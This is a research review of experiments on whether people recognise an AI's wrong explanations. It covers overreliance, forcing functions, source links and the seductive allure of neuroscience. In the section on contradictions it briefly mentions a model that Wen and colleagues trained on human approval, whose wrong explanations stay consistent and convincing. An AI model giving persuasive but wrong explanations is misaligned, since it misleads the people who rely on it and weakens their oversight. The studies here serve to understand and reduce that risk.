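Expertise seems to help people tell right advice from wrong, though many experts still accept wrong advice. It is less clear whether experts are also better at recognising wrong explanations.

In the bird experiment, experts relied more on their own judgment than non-experts did. They more often kept a correct identification when the AI was wrong, but they less often switched to the AI's correct answer after an initial mistake. That looks partly like a general readiness to reject advice. However, experts would have stayed at 46–48% if they had rejected all the advice and scored 50% if they had accepted all of it. They scored 55–57%, so they must have been selective to some extent.

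In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists rated correct advice about 1.2 points more useful than wrong advice on a scale from −4 to 4, while the other doctors rated it only 0.4 points more useful. This evidence is clearer because a general distrust of AI would lower both ratings without widening the gap between them. Task knowledge had a similar benefit in Benk and Miller's experiment, but it did not protect participants from the AI's effect on response bias.

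Even with this advantage, experts can miss many errors. The teaching experts in *EduPanel* and the physicians in Wagner and Schlippe's survey often accepted an AI's mistakes. Neither result includes a comparison with lay people, so experts may still do better than they do.

Experts and novices are hard to compare because they differ in more than knowledge. *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) instead varied how familiar the material was. Its 96 participants saw a classifier's decisions about either ordinary handwritten digits or digits in Kannada, a script from southern India, with similar examples as explanations. Familiarity changed how long participants took to respond and how correct and helpful they found what they saw.

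Expertise does not consistently raise or lower trust. Morrison and colleagues cite a chess experiment in which more expert players trusted an AI less, and a manufacturing study in which more expert practitioners accepted explanations more readily. Expertise may help programmers partly by enabling them to repair mistakes. Spitzer and colleagues cite research by Barke and colleagues in which experienced programmers could work around and correct errors in AI-generated code, while novices often struggled.

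## What recognition shows that decision accuracy does not

Suppose a person who is right 70% of the time starts using a model that is right 80% of the time, and always follows its answers. The person's decision accuracy rises by ten percentage points. But if every wrong answer comes with a wrong explanation, the person accepts all the wrong explanations, a false acceptance rate of 100%.

Other people could reach the same 80% with much better judgment. *Beyond AI advice* gives a formula for the accuracy of someone who makes a first decision, sees the model's advice and then decides again:

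accuracy = pq + p(1 − q)(1 − F) + (1 − p)qH

Here p is the person's accuracy when working alone and q is the model's accuracy. H is the share of right advice that the person accepts after a wrong first decision, and F is the share of wrong advice that they accept after a right one. The first term covers cases where the person and the model are both right, the second those where the person rightly keeps their own answer, and the third those where they rightly switch to the model's. The formula assumes that the person's mistakes are independent of the model's.

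With p = 0.7 and q = 0.8, accuracy is 0.56 + 0.14(1 − F) + 0.24H. These three invented people all score 80%:

| | Right advice accepted (H) | Wrong advice accepted (F) | Accuracy if the model is right 80% of the time | Accuracy if the model is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the model | 100% | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| Somewhat selective | 71% | 50% | 80% | 69% |
| More selective | 53% | 20% | 80% | 74% |

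The last column shows what happens if the model gets worse and people keep accepting its advice at the same rates. The original accuracy scores don't reflect these differences.

### Agreement with right and wrong advice

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight studies in which people did better with an AI's explanations but the model alone did better still. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with a model's help, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. People could have improved that much just by agreeing with the model more often.

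Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the model was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether beer reviews and Amazon book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the LSAT. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Some participants saw the model's answer and confidence, while others also saw an explanation. Explanations for reviews were highlighted words or phrases, and those for LSAT questions were short arguments written by one of the researchers. About 100 people took part in each condition.

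On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% with the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when the model also highlighted words that supported its answer. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the answer and confidence alone in any of the three tasks. But on beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the model's answer tended to raise accuracy when the model was right and lower it when the model was wrong, a difference that overall accuracy does not show.

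Book reviews were an exception, where highlighting the supporting words raised accuracy by about 5% when the model was wrong. Most of the model's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have noticed the model's obvious mistakes and become wary of it. In a sample of comments, 30% of the book-review participants said they mostly ignored the model, compared with 11% of the LSAT participants.

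The researchers also tried explaining the two most likely answers whenever the model was unsure. This made people less likely to agree with the model in those cases but did not significantly improve their final accuracy. One reason may be that people who doubted the model's answer didn't always know the right one.

Newer experiments have found similar patterns. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not measurably change how often they overrode wrong advice. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* reports that explanations made people rely on the AI more, mostly when its prediction was wrong, while accuracy hardly changed.

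Researchers can calculate such rates from ordinary decisions if they record what people chose before seeing the advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people who started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's right answer about half the time, and people followed the AI in about a third of the cases where it was wrong. Those rates give a d′ of only about 0.4.

Even a first decision doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation, because the AI's answer alone may change people's minds. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 people saw the prediction first and the explanation afterwards. With the explanation added, their accuracy stayed at 33.7% when the prediction was wrong and went from 64.8% to 62.0% when it was right. The sample is too small to rule out a useful effect.

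### Explanations that make answers easy to check

*In Search of Verifiability*, by Fok and Weld, argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people check the answer. Its main example is a maze. Finding a route to the exit can take a long search, but anyone can quickly follow a route the AI has drawn and see whether it crosses a wall. However, a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that no good route exists.

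Text can work the same way. A passage from a trusted source saying that Einstein was born in Ulm settles where he was born, but highlighted words in a film review are much less conclusive. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a review praises the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible, so the praise alone would suggest the wrong answer.

Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier studies. In eight, people working with an AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. Fok and Weld judged that the explanations let people check the AI's answer in five of these eight and in none of the other 21. In the remaining three of the eight, people also did better than either alone when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing. The pattern fits the theory well, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, presumably knowing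 the results. For example, they classified Bansal and colleagues' LSAT arguments as not letting people check the answer, although a reader can compare each argument with the question.

If the theory is right, explanations improve decisions by helping people recognise wrong answers. Decision accuracy then measures recognition only indirectly, because it also depends on how well people do without the AI. Fok and Weld illustrate this with two imaginary people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 classes. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both of them recognise perfectly when it is right. They accept its right answers and solve the other 90% of cases themselves. Avery's accuracy is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% and Blake's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%, a 27-point gap that comes entirely from how well each does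 without the AI.

Fok and Weld conclude instead from the example that researchers should measure how well the person and the AI perform together. They also defend people who follow a model that usually outperforms them. Someone who is right 60% of the time has good reason to accept the advice of an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even if that advice turns out to be wrong. By the same reasoning, always following a model that is right 80% of the time can be sensible for someone who is right 70% of the time and can't tell when the model is wrong. People with a high false acceptance rate missed errors, but their strategy may still have been sensible.

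Fok and Weld's argument covers only individual decisions. They consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to these, but accept that it may matter more to people debugging or auditing a model.

### Effort and reward

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had already tested the maze example in five studies with 731 people, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). They measured overreliance, defined as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept. They theorize that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from being right, and follow the AI when checking isn't worth the effort.

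Participants had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the route it gave passed through a wall, so anyone who followed the route carefully could catch the mistake. The researchers varied the effort and the reward:

- **Size of the maze:** Highlighting the route made no clear difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 squares. In mazes of 50 × 50, where solving the puzzle alone is hard, it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy.
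- **Form of the explanation:** Written directions ("left, up, right" and so on) led to more overreliance than a highlighted route in the two larger sizes, and were no better than no explanation.
- **Payment:** People relied less on wrong answers when each correctly solved maze earned them $0.50 instead of $0.01.
- **Visibility of the error:** When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer.

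Only 15 people saw the blue routes, and each was shown about three wrong answers. Even if their judgments were independent, the true rate of overreliance could be as high as about 6%. But the result suggests that people seldom follow advice they can plainly see is wrong, at least in a maze, where they have no other reason to agree.

Each wrong route contained the same kind of error, whether the researchers highlighted it, wrote it out or coloured it blue, so the differences must come from how easily people could find the error and how much they cared about finding it. A false acceptance rate from a recognition task likewise depends on the task's effort and reward as well as on the explanations.

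### Preferences and substitute tasks

Experiments with real decisions are expensive, so researchers often ask people to predict the AI's output or say which explanation they prefer. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such measures agree with the results of decision experiments. The study used 24 photographs of plates of food and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI explained itself either by showing four similar plates or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised. It made mistakes on a quarter of the plates. In one case, it listed apples and beets as avocados and bacon.

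In the first experiment, 183 people learned how much fat was on the plate and predicted what the AI would decide. After each prediction, they said whether the AI had used appropriate examples or ingredients. In the second experiment, 65 other people saw the AI's advice and explanation and made the decision themselves.

| | Similar plates | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | |
| AI's decision predicted correctly | 64% | 64% |
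| People who preferred this type | 62% | 38% |
| Explanations judged appropriate, overall | 83% | 79% |
| Explanations judged appropriate when wrong | 47% | 50% |
| **Second experiment** | | |
| People who preferred this type | 37% | 63% |
| Right decisions after right advice | 78% | 81% |
| Right decisions after wrong advice | 63% | 48% |

People in the second experiment preferred explanations that listed ingredients, but when the AI was wrong, they did significantly better with explanations that showed similar plates. They predicted the AI's output equally well with both types, so neither their preferences nor their predictions showed which type helped more in those cases.

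The question about appropriateness was in effect a small recognition task, and people did better on it with plates than with lists. They accepted about half of the wrong explanations of each type, although their decisions after wrong advice differed by 15 points. Recognition also depends on how often people accepted correct explanations. If the overall figures include the wrong explanations, people accepted about 95% of the correct sets of plates and 89% of the correct lists, which gives a d′ of 1.72 for plates and 1.21 for lists. If the overall figures cover only correct explanations, the values are 1.03 and 0.81. The same calculation for decisions in the second experiment gives a d′ of 1.10 with plates and 0.83 with lists, so people did better with plates on both measures.

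This is weak evidence for recognition tasks, because two types of explanation would be ranked in the same order half the time by chance. Still, it makes the experiment weaker evidence against recognition than against preferences and predictions.

Buçinca and colleagues also raise an objection that applies to recognition tasks. People who have to predict the AI's decision must study the explanation, while people deciding about the food can ignore it. A follow-up study suggests that this matters. Eleven people made the real decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the prediction task. Talking through their reasoning may have made them pay more attention to the explanations. A recognition task also requires attention to the explanation, so it measures what people can notice when they try, and people concentrating on a decision will probably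 miss more.

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) also found that ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. People watched or read explanations of an AI agent's behaviour and tried to identify its goal, which random guessing would get right 25% of the time. They were right 53.0% of the time with the best type of explanation and 34.9% with the second best, which received the lowest ratings. People's confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right.

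### Predicting the model

Simulation tasks and recognition tasks both have an answer key, but in simulation tasks the key is the model's output. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five types of explanation with 32 undergraduates. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year.

In the forward version, students studied 16 examples of the model's behaviour and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and made the predictions again. In the counterfactual version, they saw a case and the model's output, and predicted its output for a changed version of the case, first without an explanation and then with one. The researchers chose cases so that the model was wrong as often as it was right. Students therefore couldn't do well by working out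 the true answer and assuming that the model would give it.

Only two methods produced a clear improvement. LIME, which estimates how much each feature contributed to the model's output, raised accuracy by 11.3 points on the income data. Explanations based on a similar training example raised accuracy by 9.5 points on the counterfactual task. The researchers made 20 overlapping comparisons, and most estimates could be off by about ten points in either direction, so even these two results are uncertain.

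Students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how well each explanation showed "why the system thought what it did". For film reviews, a rating one point higher went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The range for the income data was almost the same. Ratings may therefore be useless or modestly useful as a guide to accuracy.

One of Hase and Bansal's examples shows how someone could judge an explanation correctly and still fail to predict the model's output. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The explanation's only condition was the word "bittersweet". When "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other words changed, the model switched to negative. A reader could rightly believe that the model had relied on "bittersweet" and still not know what it would do without that word.

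The opposite can also happen. Baer and colleagues found that some participants predicted the AI well but misunderstood its rule. The AI classified graphs by whether they contained a particular peak or valley. When the explanation's coloured region marked this feature exactly, people predicted 69.0% of the decisions, but only 14 of 51 could name the rule. When the overlap was 85%, people predicted 62.5% and 17 of 51 named the rule. At 55% overlap, predictions were close to chance and only two of 48 people named it. The least accurate explanations were therefore nearly useless by both measures. Which of the other two did better depends on the measure, but those differences could be due to chance.

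A low score on a simulation task is hard to interpret. The explanation may be unfaithful, it may be faithful but contain too little information about the new case, or the reader may have misunderstood it. A recognition task avoids the second problem because participants judge the explanation for the original case. But in a simulation task, an altered question can reveal that a convincing explanation is unfaithful.

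Because of such differences, *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) splits usefulness into several abilities, including predicting how the model responds to changes and applying what was learned to a case without an explanation. It also uses empty explanations as a control.

### Recognition without action

Recognition predicts decisions poorly if people notice errors but ignore them. This happened in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), where people followed a digital assistant's directions. The researchers warned them that a wrong suggestion was always the opposite of the correct direction. Participants sometimes knew that "left" was wrong but turned left anyway because their destination lay that way, even though a construction site blocked the route. The experts in *EduPanel* also seldom acted on their doubts about the AI.

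People can also decide well without judging the explanation. Bansal and colleagues analysed comments from 409 participants about how they had used the AI. A quarter said they made their own decision first and then used the AI to check it, and 22% said they mostly ignored the AI. Accurate decisions by such people are weak evidence that they can recognise a wrong explanation.

Many errors in explanations don't affect the answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced how the steps in models' written reasoning depended on one another, and found that only 14.4% of the faulty steps led to a wrong final answer. 79.6% had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning, and the remaining 6.0% contributed to an answer that was still right. Someone who only wants the answer could miss most of these errors without consequence.

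Researchers need to measure recognition and decisions in the same people to find out how closely the two are linked. Lim and colleagues came close by comparing error detection with preferences and stated reliance in 50 people, but their study did not include a real decision. When asked which format best supported critical evaluation, 16 participants chose the series of subproblems and only six chose the ordinary chain of thought, although participants had judged chains of thought more accurately. The most popular format overall was a plan followed by a solution, but participants located only 57.1% of the errors in it. They said they would rely most on the chain of thought, so stated reliance matched performance better than preference did.

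What people say about their reliance may not match what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.26 between people's stated reliance on an AI and how often they used its explanations in their decisions. Stated reliance accounted for about 7% of the variation in how often they used the explanations.

*Show me the evidence* (2026) has a better way to connect judgments with decisions. Participants checked factual claims with an AI's help and could choose to do more research instead of deciding straight away. Those who chose more research then said whether they thought the AI was wrong or whether they just needed more information. An ordinary accuracy score would treat these two groups alike, although only the first group claimed to have found an error. This question is about the AI's answer, so the study would need a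 second question about the explanation.

Suppose such an experiment includes 100 wrong explanations, each attached to wrong advice. People recognise 60 as wrong and reject the advice in 45 of those cases. They miss the other 40, but reject the advice in 10 of those cases for other reasons. The false acceptance rate is 40% for the explanations and 45% for the advice. These rates are similar, but people's judgments and decisions conflict in 25 of the 100 cases. Making errors easier to see might help in the 30 cases where people missed the error and followed the advice. It would do little for the 15 where they saw the error and followed the advice anyway.

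The order of the questions also matters. People who judge the explanation first may pay more attention to it and make better decisions. If they decide first, they may defend an explanation because they have already acted on it. Researchers could randomly assign half the participants to each order and compare the results.

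## Why people accept wrong explanations and what helps

Psychologists have studied what makes bad explanations appealing, mostly with explanations that people wrote. Their experiments suggest several reasons why readers might accept a model's wrong explanations. Other researchers have tested remedies. A good remedy helps people reject wrong explanations without making them reject correct ones.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

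In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested whether irrelevant neuroscience makes bad explanations more satisfying. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the 18 topics in the 2008 study, the "curse of knowledge": people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation said this happens because people have trouble taking someone else's point of view. The bad one only restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some versions also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobe, which added nothing to the reasoning.

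The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations. Adding neuroscience made the bad explanations more satisfying to novices and students, but not to experts. Experts found the good explanations less satisfying when neuroscience was added.

The versions with neuroscience were also longer, which could have caused the effect. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, therefore wrote long and short versions of each kind. In their first study, 381 students and online workers rated explanations from −3 to 3. Good explanations averaged 0.58 and bad ones −0.13. Neuroscience and length had separate effects. Explanations with neuroscience averaged 0.34, compared with 0.11 for those without, and long explanations scored higher than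 short ones by almost the same amount.

The statistical model that best fitted these ratings had no interaction between neuroscience and explanation quality. So adding neuroscience seems to have raised ratings of good and bad explanations alike, much as a change in response bias would, without making people worse at telling them apart.

In a second study, 260 people saw a good and a bad explanation together and chose the more satisfying one, or said they were equal. They chose the good one 63.5% of the time when neither contained neuroscience, 72.0% when both did, and 51.7% when only the bad one did. This fits the idea that neuroscience adds roughly the same appeal to any explanation. That appeal cancels out when both explanations contain neuroscience but helps the bad one when only the bad one does. Students accounted for most of the effect.

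A third study compared technical terms such as "parietal lobe" with plain ones such as "visual area". Ratings did not differ, so the reference to the brain mattered more than the jargon. This is some evidence against Herrewijnen and colleagues' suggestion that technical vocabulary would persuade lay readers of a medical explanation, although the effect may differ between the two subjects.

Väth and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 430 people, whose expertise ranged from no high school diploma to a senior academic post in neuroscience. Adding neuroscience raised ratings most among less expert people, while experts rated bad explanations lower when neuroscience was added. But expertise did not significantly affect how well people told good explanations from bad ones. Across all participants, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20 on the same seven-point scale, a small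 gap given that the bad ones explained nothing.

The same team had also used the curse-of-knowledge example in class for years. There, 887 biology and biochemistry students rated explanations from −2 to 2. Without neuroscience, the good explanation scored 0.87 points higher than the bad one. With neuroscience, the gap was 0.21, mainly because students rated the good explanation lower. For this topic, neuroscience seems to have made the two harder to tell apart. In the online study, ratings varied about as much between topics as between good and bad explanations, so results from one topic don't reliably predict results for others.

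These experiments show that irrelevant content can make an explanation more satisfying, but a satisfied reader may still doubt that it is correct. *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy* (2023), a meta-analysis of 60 experiments, found a mild effect overall. The effect was stronger when people rated their satisfaction or understanding than when they judged how convincing something was or gave a verdict as mock jurors. It may therefore also be weaker when people have to tell correct explanations from wrong ones than when they rate their satisfaction.

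People's existing beliefs may also affect which explanations they accept. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, gave people a newspaper article about an invented neuroscience study. Participants judged the study sound and the neuroscience persuasive when the result agreed with their views, and criticised the same study when it didn't. Weisberg and colleagues point out that nobody read a version without neuroscience, so the experiment can't show the effect of the neuroscience itself. The effect of prior belief doesn't depend on that comparison, and it could apply to a model's explanations.

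### Overestimating one's own understanding

A reader who thinks they already understand a subject has little reason to examine an explanation of it. Rozenblit and Keil showed in 2002 that people often overestimate their understanding of how things work. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes, participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

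People reported understanding less after writing an explanation than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. They found that people overestimated their knowledge of causes more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, stories such as film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses one possible reason, that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work.

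Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) found in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that trying to explain one device made people less sure that they understood others. In their second experiment, 156 people rated their understanding, from 1 to 7, of six devices, including a helicopter and a zipper. They then explained one device and rated all six again. Ratings fell from 3.47 to 3.11 for the device they had explained, and from 3.47 to 3.03 for the others. The usual interpretation is that writing an explanation exposes specific gaps in a person's knowledge, but that alone can't explain why ratings also fell for devices people hadn't explained.

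Another 172 people copied a description of a bedroom instead of writing an explanation, and their ratings also fell, from 3.56 to 3.37. About half of the usual drop may come from being asked for a rating twice. The difference between the groups may be slightly inaccurate, because the uneven group sizes suggest that more people dropped out when they had to write an explanation.

All these experiments measure what people think of their own knowledge. The idea that the illusion makes people accept a model's wrong explanations is still conjecture. It is reasonable, though, because Hong and Roth's participants became much more confident after reading GPT-4's explanations while their predictions hardly improved. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the illusion may grow as AI makes answers easier to get, because people may mistake what they can look up for what they know.

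A direct test would have three groups of people judge a model's explanations of a subject. Beforehand, one group would explain the subject themselves, another would explain something unrelated, and the third would explain nothing. If the first two groups accepted fewer explanations than the third, and the drop was the same for correct and wrong ones, the exercise would have made people humbler without helping them find errors.

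### Explanations with no content

People may also treat the presence of an explanation as a reason to comply. In a library experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at the photocopier. When the request was small, 60% agreed if the researcher gave no reason, 94% if the reason was being in a rush, and 93% if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which adds no information.

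Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same idea with a mock diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. She disliked salad but would eat it if avoiding it affected her results too much. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw nearly empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed their details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

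Nobody without an explanation chose the salad. Four people in each of the other two groups did, and both of those groups also tended to report more trust in the app. With ten people per group, a difference between zero and four could be due to chance (p ≈ .09).

The empty explanations also had some content. One promised users the best result from the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason is worthless, but the promise matters a great deal to someone deciding whether the mother should put up with salad. The four people who chose the salad after an empty explanation said they wanted the best result for her, so they may have been responding to the promise rather than to being given a reason.

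Poor explanations don't always make people more likely to follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues compared giving people no explanation with giving them bogus ones that were plausible but unfaithful. Participants judged whether a song had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest. They tended to go with their own intuition, and those given bogus explanations were less likely to follow the AI than those given none. People have opinions about pop songs, so they may have had more reason to disagree with the AI than they would with a diet app's calculation.

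Eiband and colleagues recommend that future experiments include one group that sees empty explanations and another that sees none, to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of its presence.

### Making people think before accepting advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspect that people seldom study individual explanations and instead form general habits about when to follow an AI. They tested three designs, which they call cognitive forcing functions, that interrupt these habits. In the first, people made their own decision before seeing the AI's advice and could then change it. In the second, people waited 30 seconds for the advice, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

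The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and picked a replacement from a list. A simulated AI gave advice, with an explanation that listed the ingredients it had recognised and compared possible replacements. The advice was wrong for a quarter of the meals, each time because the AI had not recognised the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A careful participant could therefore catch the mistake by comparing the AI's ingredient list with the photograph.

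The table gives the results for the first choice, the ingredient to remove. The figures for correct advice are approximate because they were calculated from the other rows and the AI's 75% accuracy.

| | No AI | Advice and explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
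| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 16 percentage points and acceptance of right advice by about five. By these figures, the response bias c moved from about −0.47 to −0.20, so people became more cautious. Sensitivity d′ rose from about 0.22 to 0.49, though this increase is only about twice its standard error.

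Another calculation suggests that people became more selective about when to follow the AI. With the forcing designs, their accuracy after wrong advice rose from 8% to 27%, while their accuracy across all meals barely changed, from 56% to 57%. If the designs had only made people ignore the AI at random, they would have had to ignore it about 46% of the time to improve that much after wrong advice, and their accuracy across all meals would have fallen to about 50%. People may have kept their own answer when they felt sure of it and followed the AI when they didn't.

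People can be selective in that way without reading the explanation. No group saw the advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the forcing designs made people examine the explanations more closely. Some of those who had to click for the advice may never have seen it. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so there is no particular evidence that deciding first works better than waiting.

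Forcing designs helped much less with the second choice, the replacement. When the AI was wrong, people got both choices right 9% of the time with forcing designs and 3% without, compared with 18% for people who had no AI. The share who followed the AI's wrong advice on both choices fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Forcing designs also take more time. A 30-second wait is long when the whole session, with 26 meals and several questionnaires, took 15 minutes on average. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. At the rates in the table, forcing designs improve the choice of ingredient only if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. With a more accurate AI, rejecting right advice would harm people's choices more than rejecting wrong advice would improve them.

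People found the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones. When the AI was wrong, they did worst with the designs they liked and trusted most, so a company that chose the design its customers liked most might end up with more uncaught errors. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing designs only when they are likely to improve the decision.

The researchers also report that people who enjoy demanding thought benefited more. But after wrong advice, correct choices of ingredient rose by similar amounts in both groups, from 8% to 29% for people who enjoy such thinking and from 9% to 26% for the rest. The groups differed more clearly only when both choices had to be right, which few people in either group managed.

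### Sources and contradictions

People who pause to think still need something to check the explanation against. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it included links to sources. Each participant saw every combination.

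Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, so the sources must have helped them tell the two apart. But sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did.

The benefit depends on people opening the links and on the linked sources being good. The researchers cite an earlier experiment in which people rarely clicked on the links, and an evaluation of AI search engines that often found inaccurate sources and unsupported statements. Checking also takes time, as Si and colleagues found when they gave people Wikipedia paragraphs to read. A source can show that a claim is false, but not whether the claim played any part in producing the model's answer, so sources help people judge an explanation's soundness but not its faithfulness.

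Contradictions within an explanation can also alert people. For example, a model might answer that Paris has not hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, then say that Paris has hosted them three times and Tokyo twice. A reader can notice the conflict without knowing Olympic history. People relied less on Theta's wrong answers when the explanations contained contradictions than when the explanations were consistent or there was no explanation.

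This evidence is weaker than the evidence for sources. The researchers used contradictions that had arisen naturally, and only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had one. Those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. The comparison also covers only wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often people would reject a right answer because its explanation contradicted itself.

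The researchers suggest that systems could highlight contradictions, but advise testing this with users first. Highlighting would help little with a model whose wrong explanations are consistent, like the one Wen and colleagues trained on human approval.

Arguments for the opposite answer also reveal a conflict, but in the experiments by Si and colleagues and by Palod and colleagues, these arguments mostly made people more cautious.

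### Training and automated checks

Teaching people about a subject doesn't necessarily protect them from bad explanations of it. The students in the 2008 experiment were taking a course in cognitive neuroscience, yet according to Weisberg and colleagues, irrelevant neuroscience attracted them more than it did students from an introductory psychology course. The experts resisted it, but they had far more training, and people who become neuroscientists may differ from other students even before that training.

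Väth and colleagues teach the problem through a classroom exercise. Students rate an explanation, then the lecturer shows the class its results, explains the experiment and compares the class's ratings with the original ones. The exercise demonstrates the problem vividly, but students don't judge new explanations afterwards, so nobody knows whether it improves their judgment. A test would need good and bad explanations on new topics, with and without neuroscience. Otherwise students could do well by rejecting anything that mentions the brain, including sound explanations.

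Warnings have a similar weakness. When Adebayo and colleagues told people to watch for spurious cues, participants who were shown TCAV scores gave lower ratings to both faulty and normal models.

Automated checks look more promising. The quality score that He and colleagues tested made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but random scores did not.

A check can also save time by pointing people to the explanations most likely to be wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of every 100 explanations are wrong, and a program flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. It flags eight wrong explanations and nine correct ones. Someone who examines only those 17 does about a sixth of the work, but more than half of the flags are false alarms, and the reader misses two wrong explanations. If readers are reassured when an explanation isn't flagged, they may be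 more likely to accept those two than they would be without the program.
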